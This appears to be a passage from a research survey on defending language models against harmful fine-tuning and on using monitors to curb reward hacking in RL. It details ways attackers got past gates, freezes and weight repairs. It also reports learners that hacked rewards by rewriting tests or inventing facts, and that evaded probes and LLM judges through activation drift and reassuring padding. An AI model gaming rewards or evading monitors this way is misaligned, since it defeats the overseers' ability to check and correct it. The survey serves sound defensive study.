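Other methods compare an example's gradient with the gradient of a behaviour the provider wants to prevent, which suits data that looks benign. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) studied emergent misalignment from insecure code. The gradients of the insecure examples tended to align with those of the harmful answers the models later gave on other subjects. In the best case, a randomly chosen insecure example ranked above a similar secure one 86.5% of the time. This ranking is useful evidence, but a filter that gets the order wrong about one time in seven would need a low threshold to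 catch most insecure examples, and would drop a lot of good code as a result.

*GradShield* (2026) scores each example by its estimated effect on the model's alignment. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) keeps training examples with moderately sized gradients and requires no trusted examples. Like the Bayesian Data Scheduler, this method may misclassify a customer's rare legitimate examples as harmful. Scoring gradients also isn't necessarily better than reading the text. In Rosser and Lee's test on financial advice, an LLM judge found far more of the bad examples than a gradient-based method did.

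### A gate inside released weights

In *Gradient Immunity*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to keep a gate running after a model is released, when someone else controls the training. They assume the developer can publish most of the model's weights but protect a small component from removal, for instance by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring layers.

The protected component sits after the last transformer layer. To build it, the developer collects the model's activations h on harmful examples and finds the directions that these activations hardly use, called their null space. A matrix W projects onto those directions. The gate then computes

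r(h) = ‖hW‖ / ‖h‖

and stops the gradient from reaching the layers below if r(h) is at or below a threshold. Suppose activations have three entries and harmful examples use only the first two. An example with h = (3, 4, 0) has a ratio of 0, so the gate blocks it. One with h = (3, 0, 4) has a ratio of 0.8 and passes. The model's answers don't change either way, because the component alters only the backward pass.

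The researchers tested Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B on three sets of harmful examples. They set the gate's threshold to block every harmful example the developer held, then trained the last five layers on about 100 harmful examples. Without a defence, Llama's attack success on BeaverTails rose from 3.5% to 78%. With the gate, it stayed at 3.5%, and attack success did not rise in any of the six combinations of model and dataset.

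The set-up nearly guaranteed that result. The attack used examples that the threshold already covered, so no gradient reached the trained layers and the model could not change. The share of harmless examples that passed is more informative. All of them passed on the two easier datasets, but on BeaverTails only 79% passed for Qwen and 69% for Llama. A customer with legitimate data on sensitive subjects could lose nearly a third of it.

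An attacker could also move the activations out of the protected region, since the layers that produce them are trainable. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen on harmless data unlike the developer's reference set, a low learning rate left the gate almost unchanged, but at 3 × 10⁻⁴ the share of harmful examples the gate blocked fell from 100% to 0%. This suggests that an attacker could easily defeat the gate by training first on harmless data at a high learning rate and then on harmful data. The output layer above the gate can also learn from blocked examples if the developer leaves it trainable.

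A larger reference set does not solve the coverage problem. As the developer adds harmful examples, their activations span more directions, and the null space shrinks. The exact null space disappeared after 13 to 91 examples, depending on the model and dataset. An approximate version handled more examples, but with 500 examples and a threshold set to block 95% of harmful data, the share of harmless examples that passed fell to just over 60%.

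The gate is a better fit for provider-run fine-tuning, where nobody can remove it and the provider limits the learning rate. There it acts as a filter based on activations and is applied again at every step.

### What these operations cost

| Operation | Extra computation | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad | A second backward pass and a reference-model pass at every step | A second gradient, and often the reference model |
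| Selective gradient masking | No extra backward pass, but 5% to 6% more training for equal general knowledge | Little |
| GradSentry | One backward pass per example, before training | The output layer's gradient for each example |
| Null-space gate | A small matrix product per example at every step | One fixed matrix |

In Yi and colleagues' tests, SafeGrad used 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time (gigabytes multiplied by hours) as plain training, or twice as much without a reference model. A provider could reduce this by storing the reference model's probabilities for its trusted prompts, since neither the model nor the prompts change.

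Scoring examples by gradient is also awkward, because the gatekeeper needs each example's gradient separately, not the batch's average. For Llama-2-7B, the output layer's gradient alone has about 131 million entries, or 262 megabytes at 16 bits each. Keeping 32 of them at once would take over 8 gigabytes, so it is easier to process one example at a time. GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, or about three to eight minutes for the customer's 10,000. GradShield's scoring takes about as much compute as one epoch of training, which adds roughly 10% to a ten-epoch job.

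*Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) moves the conflict test to this earlier stage, choosing examples whose gradients don't interfere and then training as usual. This avoids running the test at every step, but it relies on gradients measured before the learner has changed, and Qi and colleagues found that the directions that matter for safety shift during training.

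## Restrict or repair the weight change

A provider can also act only on the weights, without reading the customer's data. During training, it can control which weights change and by how much (M in the update equation). After training, it can alter the weights directly (F). These gates don't need to recognise harmful examples, but most need a small trusted set or a copy of the model from before its alignment.

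### Freezing the layers where refusal returns

If a model's safety behaviour sits in certain layers, freezing those layers should protect it. SPPFT, a 2025 method, freezes a band of middle layers for this reason, but its published tests used backdoors and ordinary instructions. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested freezing against direct training on harmful answers.

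They found the layers by experiment. They trained a LoRA adapter on harmful examples until the model stopped refusing, then ran the damaged model and the original on the same text. One layer at a time, they overwrote the damaged model's activations with the original's, for the prompt and for every new token. Overwriting an early layer changed nothing, but from a certain depth onwards, refusal returned abruptly. On Llama-3.1-8B, that depth was about halfway up the 32 layers. The layers above it still carried the attack's changes, yet they produced refusals when given the original's activations, so the damage that mattered seemed to be in the layers below.

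Freezing every layer up to that depth did not stop the attack. Lee and colleagues tried this defence on six models from four families, repeating the attack with 100 harmful examples. The original models had refused at least 91% of the test prompts. After the attack, the models with frozen layers refused 0% to 3%, about the same as without the freeze. Training all of Llama's unfrozen weights instead of an adapter made no difference. On four other models, freezing the layers published for SPPFT left refusal between 0% and 19%, and freezing the same number of layers elsewhere gave similar results.

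These figures somewhat overstate the damage, because Lee and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal only if it matched a list of refusal phrases. With the freeze, 30% of answers matched no phrase but were still rated safe by Llama Guard, compared with 7% without it. Many of these answers repeated the request and then called it illegal or unethical. Llama Guard rated all six models less harmful with the freeze, but still flagged 23% to 92% of their answers, depending on the model and run.

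The attack had moved to other layers. When the researchers repeated the overwriting test on the Llama model with layers 0 to 17 frozen, refusal returned only at layer 27 or 28, compared with layer 15 in the matching run without a freeze. When they froze only layers 0 to 5, refusal still returned at layer 15. Training only the bottom four layers reduced refusal to between 0% and 32% on all six models. OLMo-2-13B still refused at least 90% of prompts when only its last layer could change, so a severe enough freeze can work on some models.

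### Protection from accidents

With fewer harmful examples, freezing does help. These are refusal rates for Llama-3.1-8B, with ranges over three runs:

| Training data | No freeze | Layers 0–17 frozen | As many layers frozen elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 harmful | 0–5% | 91–96% | 16–24% |
| 100 harmful | 0% | 0–1% | 0% |
| 5 harmful, 95 harmless | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% |
| 15 harmful, 85 harmless | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% |
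| 35 harmful, 65 harmless | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% |

When all the data was harmful, freezing the layers preserved refusals at ten examples but no longer did at twenty-five. The limit varies between models. At twenty-five examples, OLMo-2-7B with frozen layers still refused at least 95% of prompts, while Tulu-3-8B refused 21% to 52%. In the mixed runs, Llama learned its harmless task nearly as well with frozen layers as without.

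Lee and colleagues conclude that a freeze works when a few percent of a customer's data is harmful by accident, but not when the customer chooses the percentage. Even the first conclusion may not hold for large files. A 5% share was five harmful examples in their test, but it is 500 in the customer's file of 10,000. Filtering first would reduce that number, but a guardrail with a 3% miss rate would still let through 15, as many as defeated the freeze in the mixed test. Spreading those 15 among thousands of harmless examples might weaken their effect, but the experiments never used more than 100 examples in total.

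### Limiting how far the weights move

Instead of freezing weights, a provider can let them all move but limit the distance. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Lisa*, alternate between two phases, by default 100 steps on trusted safety examples and then 900 on the customer's data. In each phase the loss is

L(θ) + (ρ/2) ‖θ − θ_start‖²

where θ_start is the weights at the beginning of the phase and ρ sets the strength of the penalty. A single step can still be large, but the penalty pulls the weights back if they drift far before the next phase.

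The researchers tested each part separately on Llama-2-7B, with a sentiment task and harmful shares from 0% to 30%:

| Training | Average harmful score | Average task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 48.28 | 95.32% |
| Alternating phases only | 46.12 | 95.18% |
| Distance penalty only | 32.46 | 87.02% |
| Lisa | 39.58 | 94.75% |

Most of the protection comes from the distance penalty, which needs no trusted data. Used alone, the penalty lowers accuracy by eight points. Adding the trusted phases recovers nearly all of that accuracy but reduces the protection somewhat. Training with Lisa takes 8.3% longer than plain training.

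Lisa also works well after a filter. Huang, Hu and colleagues used the guardrail with the 7.71% false negative rate to clean files that were 10% to 100% harmful. The average harmful score was 39.08 with the filter alone, 39.92 with Lisa alone and 34.18 with both.

Limiting how far the weights move protects less at higher learning rates. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, trained models on maths problems with 20% harmful data and varied the learning rate. With Lisa, the harmful score rose from 55.0 at a rate of 10⁻⁶ to 77.3 at 10⁻³, close to the 79.8 of an undefended model. The protection at the low rate was of little use, because accuracy on the maths was only 5.7%. Lu and colleagues also found that a model can become harmful while its weights barely move, which is another reason not to rely on distance alone.

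### Changing coordinates before freezing

Freezing individual weights can fail because safety may depend on combinations of them. Suppose a refusal depends on the sum of two weights, w₁ + w₂. Freezing w₁ doesn't protect the sum, since w₂ can still change it. But if the program expresses the weights as a = (w₁ + w₂)/√2 and b = (w₁ − w₂)/√2, it can freeze a and train b on the customer's task.

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, apply this idea to whole weight matrices:

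1. Run harmful prompts with safe refusals through the aligned model and collect each layer's input activations in a matrix H.
2. Factor HHᵀ as UΣUᵀ. The columns of U are the directions these activations use, from most to least.
3. Rewrite the layer's weights as W̃ = WU. This changes the coordinates but not the model's behaviour, because W = W̃Uᵀ.
4. Compute how strongly the loss on the refusals depends on each entry of W̃, and freeze the top 10%.
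5. Train the other entries on the customer's data.

After ordinary training on school maths, Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 20.78% of harmful requests, averaged over direct requests and three kinds of jailbreak prompt. The new method cut this to 6.90%, while maths accuracy fell from 41.17% to 38.99%. With Lisa, compliance was 9.95%, but maths accuracy was only 14.40%.

The change of coordinates accounts for a small part of the gain. When Kim and colleagues picked the important weights the same way but froze them in the original coordinates, compliance was 9.17% and accuracy was 40.41%. The main tests used only harmless training data, so they support the method for files that erode safety by accident. Given Lee and colleagues' results, though, a provider should expect direct harmful training to get around the restriction by changing the 90% of entries that are not frozen.

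### What changes when the training is over

A restriction applies during training, so if some weights can't move, the optimiser can still lower the loss by changing others. That is how the frozen Llama learned its harmless task, and also how the attack got around the freeze. A repair is applied to a finished update, which can't adjust in response. The provider can measure the damage first, try several repair strengths, and go back to the unrepaired copy if one of them ruins the model. The provider can also repair an adapter that somebody else trained.

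The disadvantage is that a repair has to separate the task from the harm after hundreds of training steps have mixed them in the same weights. If the repair removes part of the customer's task by mistake, the model has no chance to learn it another way.

### Projecting the update

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, try to separate the two with no data at all. They compare an open model's aligned weights with its base weights, from before instruction and safety training, and treat the difference in each layer as the direction of alignment:

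V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

Ĉ = V (VᵀV)⁻¹ Vᵀ

For each layer, Ĉ projects the adapter's update ΔW onto the alignment space, which V spans. If the cosine between ΔW and ĈΔW is below a threshold τ, the program replaces ΔW with ĈΔW. Otherwise, the update is already close to the alignment space and the program leaves it unchanged.

In one test, Safe LoRA changed seven layers of a Llama-2-7B-Chat model fine-tuned on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. This lowered attack success from 45.45% to 8.79% and the summary score from 50.66% to 49.79%. In a test with a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a harmless instruction set, Safe LoRA lowered attack success from 86.67% to 6.67%.

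Other researchers got much worse results than Hsu and colleagues, who brought attack success on the all-harmful PureBad file back to its original 3.03%. *Shape it Up!* found that the method gave almost no protection on a smaller model. Li and colleagues, who fine-tuned all the weights, measured a safety rate of 8% on Llama, compared with 10% for no defence. When they mixed PureBad with summaries, safety rose to 83%, but the summary score fell from 47% to 8%. The threshold may explain part of the difference, because Hsu and colleagues projected every layer for the harmful file and only seven for the mixed one. A provider who hasn't looked at the data doesn't know which kind it has.

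V is also a rough guide to safety, because it includes everything the model learned in going from base model to assistant. *CSULoRA* (2026) shrinks an update according to its overlap with such directions, but acknowledges that the subspace is only a proxy and may be noisy or incomplete.

The formula has a problem too. If V is square and invertible, Ĉ is the identity matrix, so the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues mostly use a faster version,

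C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖_F

where ‖V‖_F is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. This isn't a true projection. It multiplies the part of the update along each of V's singular directions by σ²/‖V‖_F, where σ is V's strength in that direction. If V has strengths of 0.3 and 0.4, its norm is 0.5, and C multiplies the two parts by 0.18 and 0.32. The exact version would leave both alone. Some of Safe LoRA's benefit could therefore come from making the update smaller.

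### Removing the largest directions

Lee and colleagues studied a simpler repair that needs only the update itself. It splits the update to each weight matrix into singular directions and deletes the two largest. After short attacks on the attention layers of four models, this restored refusal rates to between 76% and 100%, while deleting two random directions never raised them above 26%.

Ordinary changes to the training, which take no special skill, weakened the repair. On Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered 99% of the original refusal rate before these changes, 74% when the adapter covered more of each layer, and 35% when training also ran for eight epochs instead of three.

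An attacker who knew about the repair kept refusal at 0% after it by spreading the weight change over many directions, so that no two of them had much effect. This attack requires control of the training program, so it matters less to a fine-tuning service than to a company that hosts adapters its users trained elsewhere.

Such an attack is at least easy to spot, because its update is far more evenly spread than any of the 75 harmless updates Lee and colleagues compared it with. Ordinary attacks that the repair fails to fix are harder to detect. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless adapters, their detector caught only 3 of 14 cases in which the repair had failed, and 10 of the 11 it missed were ordinary attacks.

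### How much of a repair is just shrinking

Lee and colleagues ran a control to find out what projection adds beyond shrinking the update. They applied a Safe LoRA-style projection, at its strongest setting, to Llama-3.1-8B, which left 8% to 17% of the update's size. They then scaled the original update down to the same size in each matrix, without changing its direction. The table gives refusal rates after each repair.

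| Attack | Projection | Shrinking alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, wide adapter, five epochs | 88–96% | 48–78% |
| Ordinary, attention only, three epochs | 80–94% | 28–70% |
| Adaptive, spreads its change evenly | 94–98% | 94–98% |
| Adaptive, avoids the largest directions | 92–94% | 92–94% |

Shrinking did exactly as well as projection against both adaptive attacks, probably because these attacks had changed the weights much less, so little of the change remained after a cut of around 90%. Both attackers had also prepared for the deletion of large directions, not for projection, so the bottom half of the table is no evidence that projection withstands an attacker who expects it.

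Projection was clearly better than shrinking the weight change against ordinary attacks, which suggests that the alignment directions carry useful information. But shrinking alone still recovered a good part of the refusals. Earlier papers that compared projection with other defences, but not with an equally large shrinkage, can't show how much of the recovery came from choosing the right subspace.

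The same question applies to merging. If a provider averages the fine-tuned weights with the original aligned ones, giving the originals a share α, the result is

(1 − α)(W₀ + ΔW) + αW₀ = W₀ + (1 − α)ΔW

Plain merging with the starting model gives the original model plus a smaller update, so it is equivalent to shrinking the update. *SafeMERGE* (2025) merges only the layers whose updates point away from a subspace like Safe LoRA's, and it merges them with a separate safe model. In tests on Qwen-2, it tried a model tuned on 500 safety examples and reported that an off-the-shelf instruct model was not sufficient.

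Pruning raises similar doubts. Antidote scores each weight by its size times the size of the activations that reach it on harmful examples, then sets the highest-scoring 20% to zero. Scoring and pruning take about 2% of the total training time. On the sentiment task with 20% harmful data, the harmful score fell from 79.4 to 64.6 and accuracy fell from 95.18% to 93.35%. On maths, where the method pruned 5% of weights, the harmful score fell from 77.8 to 65.3, but accuracy fell from 21.9% to 16.1%. Unlike Lisa, Antidote didn't get worse with more epochs.

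Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues say that this works by removing harmful weights, but their controls suggest that most of the effect comes from removing important weights of any kind. The average harmful score rose only from 67.35 to 68.48 when they scored the weights on harmless data instead. When they ignored activations and pruned the largest weights, the score was 72.1, compared with 69.3 for a mask built from 1,000 harmful examples.

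Lee and colleagues draw five checks from their failures, for any defence that claims to have found where safety is stored:

1. Tell the attacker how the defence works. Both freezing and deleting the top two directions ended at 0% refusal.
2. Report the range in which the defence holds. On Llama, the freeze worked at five harmful examples and failed by 100.
3. Test harmless prompts as well. One repair brought Qwen's refusals back to 98%, but the model also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests.
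4. Compare the defence with a matched control, such as shrinking the update by the same amount.
5. Give the defender a measurement that warns when the defence has failed.

The second and fourth checks need no attacker, so a provider can run them even if accidents are its only concern.

### Training the safety back in

A repair can also add something to the model instead of only taking something away. TRACE, from Li and colleagues, prepares a LoRA adapter in advance that restores refusals when the provider adds it to a customer's model. The provider trains one such patch for each base model by repeating two steps:

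1. Switch the patch off and train the base model on one harmful batch and one harmless batch, as a bad customer might.
2. Freeze the damaged model, switch the patch on, and train only the patch on refusals and harmless tasks.

The patch therefore has to work on a model that gets steadily worse. Adding it to a customer's model takes about half a second and needs none of the customer's data.

In tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, the patched models gave safe answers to every test prompt after training on purely harmful files, and to at least 94% after training on mixed ones. Task accuracy stayed within 1.7 points of the unpatched models'. After 30 epochs of harmful training, the lowest safety rate was 98.7%. These results are far better than those of any repair that only subtracts. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) suggests a possible reason. It found that safety training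 through LoRA changes weights in directions nearly perpendicular to the ones the model mainly uses, so such a patch should interfere little with a task.

Li and colleagues left adaptive attacks and borderline requests to future work. Testing borderline requests matters because a patch strong enough to overcome any amount of harmful training might also make a model refuse too often, and measuring accuracy on maths or summaries wouldn't reveal that.

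Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, instead retrain each customer's model, using two frozen teachers. The original aligned model teaches it how to respond to harmful prompts, and the fine-tuned model, as it stood before the repair, teaches it to keep doing the task. For each token, with q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, the loss is

ℓ = Σ over v in K of q(v) log [ q(v) / p(v) ] + q̄ log ( q̄ / p̄ )

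K contains the teacher's most probable next tokens (50 in one of the tests), and q̄ and p̄ are the total probabilities left for all other tokens. This approximates the full KL divergence without comparing every token in the vocabulary.

The main tests attacked models by mixing 1,500 harmful examples into the training data for a task such as writing database queries. On Llama-2-7B, the repair cut attack success from 62.1% to 2.4%, while query accuracy rose slightly, from 61.1% to 62.6%. The repair used only 250 harmful prompts and 1,250 task examples. In a related test without the task teacher, the model was about as safe but lost four points of accuracy. Repairing a 9-billion-parameter model took about 16 minutes, which is longer per customer than applying a ready-made patch.

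The task examples must not include harmful ones. If the provider used the customer's whole file, the method would treat the 500 harmful examples as part of the task, and the compromised teacher would help preserve the behaviour the repair is meant to remove. A provider could use a guardrail to send suspicious prompts to the aligned teacher, but then the repair would again depend on recognising harm in the data.

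The repair's success also depends on the prompt template, the fixed text and system prompt that surround a user's request. Guo and colleagues used a bare template to repair Llama after an attack that had used the model's normal chat format. Even with 6,500 repair examples, attack success in the chat format stayed at 26% or higher. A provider that ran the training knows which template the customer used and can repair the model with it, but someone repairing a stranger's adapter may have to guess the template.

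Even a model repaired under the right template can look safer than it is. Guo and colleagues repaired Llama with five methods under the chat format, then switched to the bare template. Attack success rose to between 19.7% and 42.3%, which they take as a sign that the repairs were only conditional. For their own method, though, most of that rise reflects a weakness already in the original aligned model, which had an attack success of 18.6% under the bare template, compared with 19.7% for the repaired model. A repair that copies the original model's behaviour also copies its weaknesses, so the provider should test the original under every template before attributing a failure to the repair.

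## Gate rewards when the learner produces its own data

If a guardrail misses 39 harmful examples in a customer's file, that number stays fixed during training. In reinforcement learning, the number of missed hacks can grow, because a hack that gets past the gatekeeper earns a high reward and the learner then writes more like it.

Suppose a gatekeeper catches 90% of one kind of hack and 10% of another, and the learner starts by using both equally often. At first the gatekeeper catches half of all hacks. Training then makes the first kind rarer and the second more common, so the catch rate falls towards 10% even though the gatekeeper hasn't changed. This can happen even if the learner doesn't intend to deceive.

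### What to do with a flagged attempt

Researchers usually call a gatekeeper that checks the learner's attempts a monitor. Its verdict can enter the update in four ways:

- A *penalty* lowers the reward from r to r − λm. Here λ is the size of the penalty, and m is 1 for a flagged attempt and 0 for any other. In a progressive penalty, m is the monitor's score between 0 and 1.
- *Screening* leaves flagged attempts out of the group's mean and standard deviation and gives them a weight of zero.
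- *Advantage modification* cuts the reward according to how strongly the learner's activations point in a direction associated with hacking.
- *Routing* keeps the reward but sends the gradient from flagged attempts into weights that the developer later deletes.

In the earlier example of eight attempts at a coding task, one attempt passed honestly, one passed by rewriting the tests and six failed. If the monitor flags the hack, the advantages become:

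| Operation | Honest pass | Hack | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| Penalty of 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| Penalty of 2 | +2.00 | −2.00 | 0 |
| Screening | +2.45 | No update | −0.41 |
| Advantage modification | +2.10 | −1.89 | −0.04 |
| Routing | +1.98 | +1.98, in the removable weights only | −0.33 |

The row for advantage modification is based on the assumption that only the hack stands out in the learner's activations. A penalty discourages the hack, but it also rewards any change that stops the monitor from flagging it. Screening weakens that incentive, though it doesn't teach the learner that hacking is bad.

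### Three environments with loopholes

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, compared penalties and screening in three environments:

- *Coding.* The learner solves programming problems, earning 0.5 for code that compiles and 3 more for passing the tests. It can also pass by replacing the test function with its own.
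- *Medical chat.* Each patient suggests a diagnosis, which is wrong half the time. The learner earns 1 for matching a physician's answer and 0.5 for agreeing with a wrong suggestion.
- *Biographies.* The reward depends on the number of facts, the share that are true and the quality of the writing. The number of facts counts double, so the learner can gain by inventing them.

The learner was Qwen3-4B, a small open model, which answered without writing out its reasoning. The researchers trained it with GRPO for 400 steps, or 200 for biographies, and ran each setup with ten random seeds. They never prompted or trained it to hack. Without a monitor, it learned to hack in all ten runs in the standard coding environment.

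The experiments used two kinds of monitor. The first was a probe that read the learner's activations and was trained on data unrelated to the environment (for the coding task, examples of deception). The second was an LLM judge, Qwen3 235B, given a general description of reward hacking that didn't mention the loophole. The thresholds were set to flag about 5% of harmless responses in validation data.

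A coding run counted as hacking if hacks outnumbered correct answers or the learner's answers had collapsed into nonsense. With a penalty of 3, equal to the reward for passing the tests, most runs still counted as hacking. Learners trained against the judge solved only slightly more problems than before training, and those trained against the probe solved slightly fewer.

### How learners got past the monitors

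Learners trained against the probe first came to favour hacks that it already misjudged. Once hacking was common, their activations also changed so that the probe gave the same text a lower score. The researchers call this representation drift and measure it by running the same response through the trained and original models and comparing the probe's scores. The drift was mostly in the layer the probe read and one nearby.

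Learners trained against the judge added explanations and other reassuring material around the code. No single feature was strongly linked to the judge's errors, but several became much more common than in runs without a monitor. The judge's accuracy fell by 43% in the first three runs. The accuracy of three other judges not used in the training fell by 30% to 34% on the same responses, so adding a judge from another model family may help less here than when filtering a fixed file.

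A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work during training. GLM 5.1 scored 85.2% and Qwen3 235B scored 85.7%, but learners trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, while those trained against Qwen3 235B solved 12.7%. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but hurt GLM 5.1.

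A probe trained on hacks from the same environment did better. The researchers collected hacks from three unmonitored runs, trained a probe on them and repeated those three runs with the probe in place. The model didn't hack in any of the three, and its activations didn't drift. In seven runs with new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but the activations drifted as much as they had with the original probe. Preventing both hacking and drift therefore required a probe built for that exact run, which is impractical for a large model.

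### How accurate the monitor has to be

Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors by randomly flipping some of the true labels, so the monitors' errors had no pattern for the learner to exploit. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

The rewards in the coding environment show when hacking pays. Let a be the monitor's accuracy, and suppose that an honest attempt succeeds 35% of the time, as it did on average when hacking took off. The expected rewards are

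hacking: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 3(1 − a)

With a 90% accurate monitor, hacking gets a reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt gets 1.25. The 1.25 assumes that false alarms affect 10% of all honest attempts. If they affected only 10% of correct ones, as the paper's wording suggests, the honest reward would be about 1.45. Under the first assumption, the two rewards are equal at 82.5% accuracy, and hacking has the higher reward below that.

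For a success rate p and a penalty k times the reward for passing, the break-even accuracy is

a* = ½ + (1 − p) / 2k

For honest attempts to earn more reward than hacks on average, the monitor must catch more than 82.5% of hacks. Doubling the penalty lowers this threshold to about 66%. Halving the penalty raises it to 115%, which even a perfect monitor couldn't reach. In the experiments, light penalties did fail to suppress hacking.

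A single accuracy figure does not show the balance between missed hacks and false alarms. With a penalty of 3, honesty earns more expected reward than hacking only if the monitor's catch rate exceeds its false alarm rate by more than 65 percentage points. On hacks from unmonitored runs, the judge caught 67.3% and wrongly flagged 3.5% of other responses, a difference of 63.8 points. The probe's difference was only about 41 points. By this estimate, hacking earned slightly more than honesty against the judge and clearly more against the probe, even before the learner had adapted to either monitor.

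This makes the comparison with the 90% simulated monitor less striking, because that monitor had a difference of 80 points. The 70% monitor is better evidence that random errors do less damage than systematic ones, because its difference was 40 points, almost the same as the probe's.

### How much influence to give the monitor

The researchers varied the type of intervention, the size of the penalty and the threshold for flagging. Interventions that made up more of the reward suppressed hacking better, but with probes they also tended to cause more drift. In the strongest setting, a progressive penalty at twice the reward for passing, 40% of runs collapsed. In those runs, the learner stopped trying to solve the problems and produced empty or irrelevant answers that the probe didn't flag.

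Screening eliminated drift in the probe runs, but some learners still found hacks that the probe misjudged. When the monitor was a judge instead of a probe, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

Even screening with perfect labels failed in four of ten runs. The labels counted a response as a hack only if it replaced the tests and its solution was wrong. Some responses replaced the tests but solved the problem, so they stayed in the update and earned a full reward. The learner kept practising how to replace tests, and nothing penalised it when its solutions were wrong. A provider who screens should therefore flag attempted hacks as well as successful ones.

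A penalty can also appear to work while damaging the monitor. In one run with a low threshold, the probe at first flagged about 60% of responses, all of them harmless. The learner never started hacking, but its activations drifted until the probe flagged almost nothing. The probe then caught only 48% of known hacks, down from 89%. The learner's answers showed no sign of this problem, so a provider should test the probe on known hacks during training.

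Easier problems also reduced hacking. When the learner began with a 49% success rate instead of 20%, it hacked in only 60% of unmonitored runs and started about 70 steps later. Doubling the training time changed little. The break-even formula suggests that easier problems help because honest attempts earn more when they succeed more often.

*From Rebound to Remedy* (Wu and Tang, 2026) found the same relationship by making honest rewards scarcer. The learners first tried to hack and failed, then tried to solve the problems, and went back to hacking when they rarely solved them. Hacking returned sooner when Wu and Tang limited how many correct attempts could count in each update.

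### What Wong and colleagues recommend

They make six recommendations:

- Choose judges for their robustness and for errors that follow no pattern, as well as for accuracy.
- Use larger judges.
- Train probes on hacks from the same environment where that is practical.
- Set the threshold low enough to catch most hacks, even at the cost of many false alarms.
- With a probe, screen flagged attempts instead of penalising them.
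- Include easier problems, or start with them.

They tested several of these together in the other two environments. In medical chat, the original probe hadn't reduced hacking, but the improved probe reduced it by 22.4 percentage points and the improved judge by 23.2. Both brought hacking down to the level of a learner trained without the loophole. In biographies, the improved judge reduced hacking by 86.2 points and the improved probe by only 9.

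Despite these gains, the improved medical probe, at its threshold, wrongly flagged 48% of harmless responses in a test. With the improved judge, 32% of the claims in the biographies were true, up from 23% before training but below the 49% that learners reached without the loophole. Wong and colleagues say that no method fully stopped hacking without affecting performance. They tested one small model on loopholes they already understood, so a larger model in a messier environment might well be harder to control.

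### Penalties when the monitor sees every hack

Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) had much better results with penalties in *Countdown-Code*. Their learner had to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. It received one file with the problem and another with the tests, and could cheat by altering either. Because the correct answer is easy to check, the researchers knew exactly which attempts were hacks.

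They first fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini. They had kept every solution that passed its tests, including the 1.2% that had cheated. Without this fine-tuning, only two of eight models learned to hack during RL. With it, Qwen2.5-7B, which had not hacked before, cheated more than 96% of the time in the final evaluation. They then tried several remedies on that model:

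| Remedy | Hacking | Honest success |
|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions not to alter the tests | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Milder instructions | Below 20% | About 40% |
| Inoculation prompting | Below 20% | Fell, then partly recovered |
| Penalties of 0.25 to 0.75 | Below 20% | Kept improving |
| Removing the cheating solutions before fine-tuning | Near zero | About 78% |

Larger penalties worked better. A successful hack earned a reward of 1 minus the penalty, so with a penalty of 0.25, honest attempts earned more on average only if they succeeded more than 75% of the time. With a penalty of 0.75, that threshold fell to 25%. Larger penalties also reduced cheating on other coding tasks, from 38% to 15% on one benchmark and from 14% to 3% on another.

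Khalifa and colleagues recommend filtering the earlier data where possible and using a penalty otherwise. Filtering requires an exact check of every solution, but only once, while the penalty requires a check at every step, although here a program could compare the submitted files with the originals. Filtering alone won't always prevent hacking, because two models learned to hack without seeing any cheating examples in the fine-tuning data.

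### Routing when the monitor has a blind spot

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* used the same environment with a weaker monitor. The monitor caught every attempt that replaced the tests with trivial ones but missed other hacks, such as removing the test that limits each number to one use. With a penalty, Qwen3-8B stopped using the hack the monitor detected but removed the one-use test in about 26% of attempts. A developer who relied on the monitor would have concluded that the learner no longer hacked.

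The researchers' alternative, GRAFT, uses the monitor to decide which weights learn from an attempt:

1. Add two adapters to a frozen model, called retain and forget, and keep both switched on while the learner writes its attempts.
2. Compute advantages from the unmodified reward, leaving flagged attempts out of the group's mean.
3. Update both adapters on unflagged attempts. On flagged ones, update only the forget adapter, at double strength.
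4. At the same time, train the retain adapter alone in an anchor environment, a related task without the loophole.
5. After training, delete the forget adapter.

To keep the optimiser from cancelling the doubling in step 3, GRAFT rescales each update by the size the gradients had before routing.

With both adapters on, the learner used the trivial-test hack in up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the forget adapter reduced every kind of hacking to nearly zero. On a version of the task without the loophole, the learner then solved about 16 percentage points more problems than the starting model. When the researchers trained the same two adapters without routing and then deleted one, the learner still hacked in about 22% of attempts.

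The blind spot did little harm because the hacks the monitor could detect still earned a full reward during training. Training therefore gave the learner no incentive to find others, and the undetected kinds never became common. The researchers suggest two more explanations for cases where undetected hacks do appear, though they have little evidence for either. The forget adapter may already make such hacks probable, which leaves less for the retain adapter to learn, or it may absorb most of each update.

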